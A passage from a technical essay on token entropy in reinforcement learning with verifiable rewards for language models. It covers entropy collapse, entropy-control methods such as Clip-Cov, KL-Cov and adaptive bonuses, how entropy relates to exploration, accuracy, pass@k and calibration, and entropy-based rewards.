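| 1,246 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
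| 616 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

With the full set, entropy was 0.118. Entropy changed little until the set became very small, then dropped sharply. The paper attributes this to diversity, but the difference between similar and random problems is small at every size and reversed at 5,031 problems. The number of problems seems to matter more than how similar they are.

### Positive and negative advantages

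In another pair of runs by Jin and colleagues, entropy ended at 0.015 when training excluded tokens with negative advantages and at 0.884 when it excluded tokens with positive advantages. They conclude that positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. Removing the gradients of only a small random subset of positive-advantage tokens raised final entropy from 0.018 to 0.058.

One explanation is that the policy mostly draws likely tokens, so rewards mostly reinforce likely tokens and penalties mostly weaken them. This explanation is incomplete, because when a policy learns from its own fresh samples, adding the same constant to the advantages of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the expected gradient. Giving right responses +1 and wrong ones 0 therefore has the same expected effect as giving right ones 0 and wrong ones −1. Something beyond the expected gradient must explain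 why entropy differs between the two runs.

The experiment shows that the balance between positive and negative advantages is an effective way to control entropy, but it doesn't establish why. Clipping is one possible reason. Clipping at the upper limit affects only positive advantages and lowers entropy, while clipping at the lower limit affects only negative advantages and raises it. Random variation between samples and large steps may also contribute.

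### Entropy bonuses

The most direct way to prevent a decline is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. In the runs of Jin and colleagues, a bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 reduced the collapse in entropy, but with a coefficient of 0.002, entropy kept rising later in training. A coefficient that is safe early in a run can thus become too large later, when the rewards lower entropy less strongly.

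The adaptive entropy bonus introduced in Skywork-OR1 has a coefficient that changes during training. After each training step, the coefficient rises by a fixed amount if entropy is below a threshold and falls by the same amount otherwise. The bonus applies only while entropy is below the threshold. With the threshold set to the starting entropy of 0.366, average entropy first dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around that level, ending at 0.309. The initial drop occurs because the coefficient takes time to grow. The method also cannot lower entropy that is too high, since it can only switch the bonus off.

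### Looser upper clipping

Raising the upper clipping limit needs no extra term in the objective and almost no computation, but it doesn't steer entropy toward a target value. In the Clip-Higher run, entropy ended at 0.539, well above where it started. Petrenko and colleagues saw entropy rise uncontrollably when they trained Qwen3-32B on AppWorld with *DAPO*'s limits. Their variant, ADAPO, adjusts how far the upper limit lies above 1. This distance starts at 0.28 and stays between 0.20 and 0.32, growing by 5% when entropy is below its initial value and shrinking by 5% when entropy is above it. This kept entropy steady in their experiments.

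Runaway entropy can ruin a training run. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied *DAPO* runs in which the reward suddenly fell by more than half, and found a sharp rise in entropy each time. They had selected settings prone to such failures, so the results don't show how common the failures are.

They then used the first-order formula to remove updates with a large predicted increase in entropy, and training remained stable in all four combinations of model and data set. Also removing updates with a large predicted decrease made the runs fail earlier than they did with no filter. With Gemma3-4B, a Google model, training failed at about step 250 instead of 500. This is good evidence that the sign of the formula's predictions is useful, even though its estimates of size are poor.

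### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues target the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. For each token in a batch, they subtract the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiply the two differences. The product is large when a likely token appears in a correct response or an unlikely token appears in an incorrect one.

Clip-Cov removes the gradients of some of these tokens. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), it randomly selects tokens with a product between 1 and 5, and the number selected is 0.02% of all tokens in the batch, or 600 in a batch of three million. KL-Cov keeps the gradients but adds a KL penalty for the tokens with the highest products, which discourages large changes to their distributions. Liu and colleagues apply this penalty to the top 0.02%.

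According to verl's documentation, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than in the GRPO baseline once the baseline's entropy had levelled off. Jin and colleagues measured a final entropy of 0.209 with Clip-Cov and 0.197 with KL-Cov. *What Broke & Why* reports that Clip-Cov kept entropy between about 0.64 and 0.73 during agent training, after several other methods had failed.

Clip-Cov can also fail. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it answered 60.8% of the MATH500 problems correctly at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Responses grew to the length limit, and most no longer contained a final answer in the required format. With nearly every response wrong, there were few differences in reward to learn from, and in most updates Clip-Cov selected no tokens, so it could not help the model recover. Both methods also rely on batch averages,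 so their estimate of a token's effect at its own step can be wrong.

### Steering entropy along a curve

Several methods from 2026 schedule entropy over the course of training, much like a learning rate. Entrocraft, by Li and colleagues, compares the current average entropy with a chosen range before each update. It discards responses with positive advantages if entropy is too low, and those with negative advantages if it is too high. The range can move during training. Of the schedules the team compared, a linear decline from a high value to a slightly lower one worked best, and training continued to improve for up to four times as long before levelling off.

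The drawback is that the program discards every rewarded response whenever entropy is too low. If this happens often, training resembles the run without positive advantages, which reached an entropy of 0.884 but scored lower on the mathematics benchmarks than ordinary GRPO. The method also has less data to use as the model improves, because fewer responses are wrong.

REPO, by Petrenko and colleagues, keeps all responses and lowers the advantage of likely tokens relative to unlikely ones, which directly reduces the covariance. REPO doubles the strength of this correction when entropy is below its initial value and halves it when entropy is above that value. If the strength becomes very small, its sign can flip, so the correction can also reduce entropy. Entropy stayed steady in their runs, but the target is constant, and Li and colleagues found that a declining schedule worked better.

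In PAPO, Zhang and colleagues use entropy polarity to adjust each token's weight. When entropy falls quickly, the method strengthens updates with positive polarity and weakens those with negative polarity. As the decline slows, the weights return towards normal. Training needs both kinds of update. Training only on positive polarity preserved entropy but hurt rewards, while training only on negative polarity improved rewards at first and then depleted entropy. PAPO responds to the slope of the entropy curve rather than to a target level, and it switches off when entropy is extremely low. It can slow a collapse but isn't designed to reverse one.

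## What average entropy says about exploration

Methods that keep entropy from falling assume that a policy with higher average entropy tries more different responses to the same prompt, finds more that earn a reward, and therefore learns more. This assumption comes from older reinforcement learning, and Taricco observes that the meaning of entropy changes between settings. In classical online training, entropy encourages exploration and makes improvement smoother, whereas in RLVR, researchers associate it with diverse reasoning, calibration and collapse.

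The assumption holds only if higher entropy produces more varied responses and that variety leads to better results. A policy that can phrase one wrong solution in many ways produces varied responses but learns little from them.

### Entropy and wording

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, by Jin and colleagues, tests whether entropy and response diversity are correlated. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with entropy-bonus coefficients of 0.002, 0.001, 0 and −0.001. The negative coefficient pushes entropy down. During each run, they sampled responses to AIME 2024 problems and measured the diversity of their n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. For each n from 1 to 5, they divided the number of different n-grams in the responses by the total number, then multiplied the five ratios.

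Diversity rose and fell with entropy. Their rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities always rise and fall together, averaged 0.88 over the four runs. A shared downward trend can't fully explain this, because entropy rose late in the run with the largest bonus and diversity followed a similar course.

N-gram diversity measures wording, however. With two four-word responses, and n-grams of up to four words, it gives these values:

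| Pair of responses | N-gram diversity |
|---|---|
| "so x is 4" and "so x is 4" | 0.06 |
| "so x is 4" and "thus x is 4" | 0.31 |
| "so x is 4" and "so x is 7" | 0.31 |

Replacing a connecting word raises the measure as much as changing the answer does, and random text would score close to the maximum. The correlation therefore supports the claim that a policy with higher entropy varies its text more, which is close to what entropy means. It doesn't show that the policy tries more approaches to a problem.

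Cheng and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring meaning by comparing sentence vectors. They found that unusual sentences had higher entropy, but an unusual sentence can still be part of a familiar solution.

### Entropy and the variety of answers

A response determines its final answer, so whole-sequence entropy splits into two parts:

H(response) = H(answer) + H(response | answer)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the text once the answer is known. It includes uncertainty about the method as well as the phrasing, and in long responses it can be far larger than the uncertainty about the answer.

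AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so the entropy of the answer cannot exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If responses are 1,000 tokens long and average entropy is 0.1 nats per token, whole-sequence entropy is 100 nats, and at least 93 of those come from differences in text between responses with the same answer. If the average falls to 0.02, the total is 20 nats, still enough for every possible answer to be equally likely. The average would have to fall below 0.007 to limit the variety of answers. A policy with an average of 0.1 could also give the same answer every time.

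Answer diversity is easy to measure separately, because the grading program already extracts the answers. If 12 of 16 responses to a problem end in 19 and the other four in 21, there are two distinct answers, and the entropy of their frequencies is 0.56 nats. Measuring the variety of methods takes more work, because a person or another model has to judge which responses use the same method.

A problem usually has one correct answer, so a policy that has learned to solve it should give that answer every time. Settling on one answer is harmful only if that answer is wrong. Variety in methods can be useful even when all the answers are right, because a method that is unnecessary for one problem may be needed for another.

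Training can also increase variety without raising logged entropy. In PrAg-PO, Lu and colleagues pair each training problem with a randomly chosen prompt template. Depending on the template, the model is told to reason freely, reason between tags, or check its solution separately. When a template specifies a format, the model is rewarded for following it. Without these rewards, the model largely ignored the instructions, went back to free-form reasoning and broke down after about 1,500 steps.

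As an example, Lu and colleagues gave a trained model the same problem about powers of complex numbers with three templates. One response converted the numbers to exponential form, another emphasized reducing the exponent 2,022 modulo 3, and the third started from the fact that two of the numbers were conjugates. The team acknowledges that the solutions are mathematically similar, and one problem is weak evidence that reasoning is more diverse in general.

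Average entropy was smoother than in a comparison run with *DAPO*'s clipping limits and a single template, and large fluctuations began later, but it was not consistently higher. This may be partly because the program computes entropy after choosing the template, so the logged value leaves out the unpredictability that the choice adds to responses. Even if it were included, a choice among 13 templates would add at most ln 13, or about 2.6 nats, to a whole response, which is 0.0026 nats per token over 1,000 tokens.

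The scores are averages over all questions in five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | *DAPO* limits | PrAg-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.5 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

PrAg-PO did better with all three models, so higher average entropy isn't necessary for better results. Part of its lead may come from checkpoint selection. Lu and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, and the PrAg-PO runs kept improving for longer, so they had more good checkpoints.

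### A formula for accuracy

The best-known quantitative link between entropy and results comes from *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families on mathematics and programming problems. They used four algorithms, including GRPO, and added neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. In every experiment, validation accuracy R and average entropy H followed a curve of the form

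R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Since exp(H) is the effective number of choices, accuracy rises linearly as that number falls towards one. At zero entropy, exp(H) is 1 and accuracy reaches b − a, which the team interprets as the ceiling for that model and data. With a = 15.4 and b = 55.4, for example, accuracy would be 30.0% at an entropy of 0.5, 38.4% at 0.1 and 40.0% at zero, so a policy with an entropy of 0.1 would have less than two points left to gain.

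Averaged over the 11 models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, those figures had reached 94% and 93%.

Cui and colleagues also fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used the formula to predict the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three algorithms gave the same curve with Qwen2.5-7B. The constants also changed smoothly with model size, which suggests that small models can help predict the results of larger ones.

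The formula seems at first to contradict the exploration argument, because accuracy is highest where entropy is lowest. Chen and colleagues therefore list it among the findings that favour low entropy. Cui and colleagues instead conclude that the policy gains reward by losing entropy, and that learning stalls when none is left.

The fit can't show that the loss of entropy causes the stall. Suppose entropy falls from 0.5 towards zero while accuracy rises from 30% towards 40%, and each covers half of its remaining distance every 100 steps. Accuracy would then be 40 − 20H throughout, and the example curve above would match it to within 0.7 points. Both could follow these paths even if entropy had no effect on accuracy, levelling off as the policy learned what it could from the problems. A good forecast can't show causation either, since early progress can predict later progress without causing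 it.

Interventions give better evidence, and they changed the relationship between entropy and accuracy. The team's KL-Cov method kept entropy far higher than plain GRPO did and also reached higher accuracy, whereas the GRPO curve, if it were a fixed law, would predict lower accuracy at that entropy. According to verl's documentation, KL-Cov's average over seven benchmarks was 2.0 points above GRPO's for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.4 points above it for Qwen2.5-32B. On AIME 2024, the larger model scored 21.8% with GRPO and 36.8% with KL-Cov.

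This supports the view that the apparent ceiling is specific to a particular way of training, and it is the paper's best evidence that preserving entropy can help. But the method also changes which tokens the policy learns from, so the gain may not come from entropy alone. Raising the upper clipping limit, another way to preserve entropy, gained less than 1.5 points with either model, and it lowered the 7B model's score on AIME 2024 from 21.2% to 18.1%.

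Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may not be universal. They mention studies in which entropy behaved differently with other starting models or with training data from outside the current policy.

### Equal accuracy at very different entropies

Jin and colleagues found that accuracy can rise without a lasting loss of entropy. In one run, an adaptive bonus brought entropy back to around its starting value, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 45.4%. The matching GRPO run, in which entropy collapsed, reached 45.0%.

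Their main comparison covers 19 trained versions of the same model, which differ in clipping limits, number of updates and method of entropy control. Grouping these by final entropy separates two effects that a single accuracy score would hide. Avg@64 is the average accuracy over 64 responses per problem, while pass@64 counts the problems solved by at least one of them.

| Final entropy | Models | Mathematics, avg@64 | Mathematics, pass@64 | Programming, avg@64 |
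|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.02 | 4 | 44.2 | 69.4 | 11.6 |
| 0.02 to 0.07 | 5 | 44.4 | 72.0 | 8.9 |
| above 0.1 | 10 | 44.2 | 73.6 | 6.6 |

The lowest-entropy and highest-entropy groups had the same average accuracy in mathematics, although individual entropies ranged from 0.015 to 0.884. But the models with higher entropy solved more problems at least once. In programming, which was not in the training data, the models with the lowest entropy were the most accurate. Their pass@64 was 32.8%, the same as in the highest-entropy group, so they solved about as many problems but more reliably.

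All these scores come from sampling at T = 1. At that temperature, a policy with higher entropy is more likely to sample an unlikely token that spoils a solution, which could explain some of its disadvantage in programming.

The grouped results are suggestive but imprecise. Solving one more AIME problem raises the average pass@64 by 0.67 points, and each configuration has only one training run. The scores come from the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025, while the entropies come from the end of training, so the two may describe different weights.

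Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and each benchmark score:

| Benchmark | Correlation with avg@64 | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval | 0.63 | −0.32 |

LiveCodeBench tests programming, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, and the other five benchmarks test mathematics. The correlations with pass@64 are positive on all five, while those with avg@64 vary in sign. Jin and colleagues conclude that entropy is not a reliable proxy for performance on most benchmarks. In mathematics, though, models with higher entropy do seem to solve a wider range of problems when given many attempts.

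That relationship doesn't carry over to other tasks. The model with the highest entropy, 0.884, had the lowest average pass@64 on LiveCodeBench and IF-Eval, at 44.3%, compared with 55.3% for the untrained model and 52.5% for plain GRPO with four updates per batch. High entropy after training therefore doesn't show that a model has kept the range of abilities it started with.

Runs with low entropy can also reach high accuracy. One run used Cheng and colleagues' bonus, which favours uncertain steps, but its average entropy was only 0.017. Its mathematics accuracy was 45.5%, the second highest of the 19. In the experiment on training-set size, training on the 616 similar problems gave an accuracy of 45.1%, compared with 44.1% for the full set, despite much lower entropy, though pass@64 was lower (69.6% compared with 74.4%). Training on 616 randomly chosen problems gave almost the same low entropy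 but an accuracy of only 41.2%. The 3.9-point difference between the two 616-problem runs was larger than the difference between the best and worst of the 19 models.

### Gains from random rewards and lower entropy

Chen and colleagues describe several studies in which training a policy to be more certain seemed to help, though it should have done harm if exploration were the main source of improvement. Two teams trained models to minimize entropy directly and reported substantial gains without checking any answers. Another found that Qwen's mathematics models improved on MATH500 when a coin flip decided the rewards.

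One proposed explanation for the coin-flip result is that the models had seen MATH500 problems before. Clipping would then favour responses that were already likely, including memorized solutions. Other researchers dispute the gains, attributing them to quirks of the algorithms and the evaluation.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and found gains in all three families, so contamination of Qwen's training data can't fully explain them. Minimizing entropy was not enough to improve performance, and they concluded that neither clipping nor the lower entropy it produces caused the gains.

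Simple arithmetic shows how greater certainty can still raise accuracy without any new discoveries. Suppose half of all problems have a correct answer with a probability of 60% and one wrong answer with 40%. For the other half, the correct answer has only 2% and the wrong one 98%. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one makes the policy more certain:

| | Before | After |
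|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, easier problems | 60% | 69% |
| Correct answer, harder problems | 2% | 0.04% |
| Average accuracy | 31.0% | 34.6% |
| Average pass@64 | 86.3% | 51.3% |

Accuracy rises because the policy chooses its preferred answer more often. This helps on the easier problems and barely lowers accuracy on the harder ones, which the policy already got wrong nearly every time. Pass@64 falls because the rare correct answers to the harder problems almost disappear.

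This loss reduces the chance of at least one correct answer to a harder problem in a group of 16 responses from 28% to 0.7%. With no correct response to compare with the wrong ones, most of the harder problems would no longer contribute to GRPO's reward-driven update. The policy's average accuracy would rise while it lost the chance to improve on these problems. Whether entropy falls for a good or bad reason therefore depends on which answers lose probability.

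### Training on 32 problems

Small training sets make this risk greater, because the policy sees the same few problems again and again. Entropy fell much further with 32 specialized problems than with 1,000 in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, who tested whether HEAL, their mixture of general questions and an entropy-matching reward, could make up for the missing data. The scores are averages over two benchmarks per field, and HEAL uses the same 32 specialized problems:

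| Model | Training data | Medicine | Physics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 problems | 41.7 | 32.3 | 34.6 |
| | 1,000 problems | 44.7 | 36.2 | 39.2 |
| | HEAL | 44.7 | 37.2 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32 problems | 49.2 | 42.6 | 47.4 |
| | 1,000 problems | 56.7 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| | HEAL | 50.8 | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 32 problems | 44.1 | 20.8 | 31.6 |
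| | 1,000 problems | 63.9 | 21.8 | 33.7 |
| | HEAL | 46.4 | 22.4 | 34.6 |

HEAL raised entropy to about the level reached by training on 1,000 problems. In physics and programming, it also scored higher than the larger set with all three models, which fits the exploration argument. In medicine, it matched the larger set only with the smallest model and was 17.5 points behind with Llama. The 1,000 medical problems came from the same two collections as the test questions, and they probably taught the models things they could not learn from HEAL's 32 problems, however varied their attempts.

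HEAL's entropy reward improves scores beyond what the additional questions achieve alone. With 384 randomly chosen general questions and no entropy reward, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 42.0% in medicine, 33.9% in physics and 35.9% in programming. Adding the reward to this mixture raised those scores by 1.8, 2.5 and 3.6 points. The reward is large enough that a wrong response with the desired entropy pattern earns as much as a correct response without it.

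This is evidence that the pattern of entropy can be a useful training target, but not that raising average entropy is enough. The reward compares entropy step by step, so it can change where the policy is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is. HEAL also uses the entropy of the most uncertain fifth of tokens to select general questions for "exploratory diversity", which assumes that entropy and diversity are correlated.

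A plain entropy bonus did worse. Average entropy rose out of control late in training, making the policy more random without a matching gain in accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 42.8% in medicine, 34.4% in physics and 38.3% in programming. The physics and programming scores were the lowest among the five entropy-control methods that Liu and colleagues compared.

### Reading a rising, flat or falling curve

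A falling entropy curve usually means that the policy's wording is becoming more uniform, provided that response length and the mix of prompts haven't changed much. The policy can keep learning as entropy falls. In Cui and colleagues' runs, accuracy rose fastest while entropy fell fastest. Validation accuracy shows whether the policy is still improving, and pass@k on the same problems shows whether it is losing solutions it used to find occasionally. When accuracy is rising, there is little reason to intervene if pass@k holds steady, but a falling pass@k means the policy is becoming more reliable on some problems at the expense of others.

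Pass@k doesn't require exactly k responses per problem. With n responses, c of them correct, the estimate for any k up to n is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With one correct response among 16, pass@8 is 50%. Guessing can inflate pass@k on questions with few possible answers. Random guessing on a four-option question gives a pass@8 of 90%, so a more random policy could seem to have a wider range of abilities. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so even 64 random guesses include the correct one only 6% of the time.

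A flat entropy curve doesn't show whether a policy has learned anything. Accuracy more than doubled in the run where Jin and colleagues' adaptive bonus brought entropy back to its starting level, but a policy that had learned nothing could produce the same flat curve. Validation accuracy distinguishes these cases. Counting distinct answers on a fixed set of problems can also reveal changes that don't show up in average entropy, for example if the policy has settled on one wrong answer but still phrases its reasoning in many ways. Where the answers agree, comparing the methods used to reach them shows whether any useful variety is left.

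When entropy rises, the policy may be trying more approaches, or its output may be breaking down. The number of distinct answers can't distinguish the two, because a failing policy also produces many different wrong answers. A wider search should raise pass@k and eventually validation accuracy, while in a breakdown accuracy falls and the responses become visibly worse. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends checking the spread of rewards and the length of responses when entropy collapses and then explodes. Training reward can't replace a separate validation score, because it can rise while accuracy falls, as it did for 1,302 steps in one of Verma's runs.

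## What average entropy says about predictability

Low average entropy makes the next token easy to guess for someone who has the policy's probabilities and the text so far, but the whole response can still be hard to predict.

### Guessing the next token

The best guess at any step is the most probable token. Entropy, H, is the average surprisal, and the most probable token has the lowest surprisal, so its surprisal is at most H and its probability is at least exp(−H). Because exp(−H) is convex, the bound also holds for averages over many steps. If average entropy is 0.1 nats, the best guess matches the sampled token at least about 90.5% of the time.

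The actual success rate can be much higher than the bound. The distribution with a 93.5% favourite and a long tail has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the bound guarantees a success rate of only 50%, but guessing the favourite succeeds 93.5% of the time. Neither figure applies to a person who reads the text without access to the probabilities.

### The perplexity of the policy's own samples

The perplexity of a set of texts is the exponential of their total surprisal divided by their number of tokens. If the policy wrote the texts, the expected surprisal at each step is the token-level entropy. The exponential of the pooled token mean of the entropy is therefore close to the perplexity of the policy's own samples when the batch is large. A pooled mean of 0.1 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.105.

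Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a similar result for a single long text. As the text gets longer, the average surprisal of its tokens converges to the average entropy of the distributions they came from. At each step, the expected difference between surprisal and entropy is zero whatever the preceding text, so these differences tend to cancel. If each has a standard deviation of 0.78 nats, as in the four-token example, the two averages typically differ by about 0.025 nats after 1,000 tokens.

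In tests with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the two averages stayed within two standard deviations of each other. This held even though very long texts could become repetitive or ungrammatical. Low perplexity on a model's own samples is therefore not evidence of their quality.

Average entropy is also a poor guide to how well a model predicts text it didn't write. When Mudireddy and colleagues ran Llama on a magazine article and on a text by ChatGPT, average surprisal was several standard deviations above average entropy. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction tuning and changes in temperature lowered the entropy of models' own text but raised their average surprisal on human text.

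Training can make a model's own writing more predictable while making it worse at predicting human writing. Suppose human writers use "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40% of the time. For a model with the same probabilities, entropy and average surprisal on human text are both 0.673 nats. If training changes the model's probabilities to 90% and 10%, its entropy falls to 0.325 nats, but its average surprisal on human text rises to 0.984 nats.

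### From the next token to the whole response

The earlier figure of 100 nats, for 1,000 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.1 nats, is equivalent to an even choice among about 10⁴³ responses. Suppose every step has two options, one with probability just under 98%, which gives an entropy of 0.1 nats. Someone who always guesses the more likely option is right about 98% of the time but makes the first mistake after about 49 tokens on average. The chance of predicting all 1,000 tokens correctly is about one in a billion.

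Low average entropy does not make a long sample predictable, even when the model has memorized the text. On an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, Llama's average entropy was 0.11 bits (0.076 nats), and Mudireddy and colleagues put the average probability of the correct next token at about 99%. They calculate that a randomly sampled continuation would still depart from the book after about 100 tokens.

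Entropy collapse doesn't necessarily remove uncertainty about the full response. One of the GRPO runs described earlier ended with an average entropy of 0.018 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, that adds up to 18 nats, which is equivalent to choosing uniformly among about 66 million responses.

### Predictable, correct and calibrated

A policy that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly predictable and never correct. Calibration is a separate property. A calibrated policy is right, for example, 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, so an inaccurate policy can be well calibrated if its confidence is as low as its accuracy.

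Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports calibration errors above 0.3 on mathematics for every base model in its comparison, mainly because of overconfidence. Confidence increased further during RLVR, which made the overconfidence worse.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning. GRPO improved accuracy more, but the model stayed overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning produced much better calibration. The paper measures confidence by the probability of the token that states the final decision. The models nearly always gave this token a high probability, so GRPO had few lower-confidence responses to reinforce.

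The probability of the final token can be misleading because it depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose a policy picks one of two methods with equal probability, each leading to a different answer, and then states the answer with a probability of 99.9%. Entropy is almost zero at the answer token, but given only the prompt, each answer has a probability of about 50%.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* measures the average log-probability per token of complete responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses higher values than incorrect ones. After GRPO, both kinds were more probable and the gap between them was narrower. The change was largest with the negative entropy bonus, which worsened entropy collapse, and smallest with the largest positive bonus.

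The rise in both probabilities is almost the same observation as the fall in entropy, since a policy's average surprisal on its own text estimates its entropy. The narrower gap is also hard to interpret, because log-probabilities cannot rise above zero. If correct responses averaged −0.20 and incorrect ones −0.40, dividing every value by ten would reduce the gap from 0.20 to 0.02. The responses would keep the same ranking, so confidence would separate correct from incorrect ones just as well. A measure based on ranks avoids this problem.

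### Entropy on the prompt

The model's entropy at each position of the prompt measures how uncertain the model is about the wording of the question. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, this prompt entropy fell during training and then levelled off. It fell more on AIME 2024 problems than on the instruction-following prompts of IF-Eval.

Prompt entropy barely predicted whether the model would solve a problem. Its rank correlation with the share of correct answers among 64 responses to each prompt averaged 0.07 over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, and it stayed small throughout training. A problem's difficulty need not match how unusual its wording, names or numbers are.

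### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about what a response means. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the calculation in three steps. A program samples several responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy over the groups:

H(semantic) = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

Here p(C) is the probability of group C. Two responses belong to the same group if each implies the other. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses a separate language model to judge this and estimates p(C) as the share of responses in the group. It also divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which gives a value between 0 and 1. The earlier 12-to-4 split between two answers scores 0.20 on this scale.

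For mathematics problems, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* groups responses by their final answer and weights each response by its probability. With long responses, a single sample can dominate the result, because a difference of 10 nats in total surprisal changes the weight by a factor of about 22,000. Counting all responses equally avoids this problem.

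Semantic and token-level entropy can disagree in both directions. The first two policies below write 1,000-token responses with many wordings. The other two have near-certain tokens throughout, except that the third policy makes an even choice among four solutions at its first step:

| Policy | Average token-level entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Many wordings, one correct answer | 0.1 | 0 |
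| Many wordings, one wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 |
| Four fixed solutions with different answers | 0.0014 | 1.386 |
| One fixed solution with a wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

The policy with four solutions has about one-seventieth of the token-level entropy of the first policy, but its answer is much harder to predict. Averaging over 1,000 steps almost hides the one choice that determines the answer. Work on factual mistakes is more familiar with the opposite error, where entropy overstates uncertainty. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, explains that different wordings of the same meaning inflate ordinary entropy estimates.

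Semantic entropy can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests that token probabilities may catch some of these cases, because a model can repeat an answer while giving its words a low probability. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) therefore combines both kinds of measure, but finds that consistent, confident false answers are still hard to identify.

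*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* orders training problems from low to high semantic entropy, on the assumption that problems with consistent answers are easier. A problem that the policy always gets wrong in the same way would also come first, which complicates using semantic entropy to measure difficulty.

### Low entropy as a reward

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that rewarding low entropy without checking any answers produced early gains but had limits to scaling. If low entropy were a reliable sign of good reasoning, the policy should have kept improving. Three other studies help explain both the gains and the limits.

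In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems. They used GRPO with three alternative rewards: the negative of the response's mean token-level entropy, its average log-probability per token, and "self-certainty", which measures how far the token distributions are from uniform. The percentages of correct answers below are for the token-entropy reward:

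| Model and benchmark | Before training | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH500 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 30.8 | 15.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 61.5 | 42.3 | 38.5 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 52.4 | 54.0 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |

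Zhang and colleagues describe a general pattern of gains until about step 20, followed by decline. The Qwen3 models fit this pattern better on AIME than on MATH500, where they were still well above their starting scores at step 80. The difference may be due to the length limits, which were 20,480 tokens per response on AIME but only 3,072 on MATH500, where a model could raise its score just by finishing within the limit. The AIME scores are also imprecise, since the fall from 50.0% to 30.8% amounts to about five problems.

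Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, studied this effect directly. They allowed about 4,000 tokens per response and used the negative sum of the token-level entropies as the reward, so on average the reward was the negative of whole-sequence entropy. A second set of runs simply penalized length. The table compares the start of training with the best checkpoint of the entropy runs on AIME 2024:

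| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean length (tokens) | Responses that hit the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 → 21.7 | 4,077 → 3,511 | 97.1 → 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.3 → 34.2 | 4,092 → 3,344 | 98.3 → 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13.8 → 15.8 | 3,931 → 3,903 | 84.2 → 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.0 → 7.1 | 2,177 → 1,910 | 37.5 → 30.0 |

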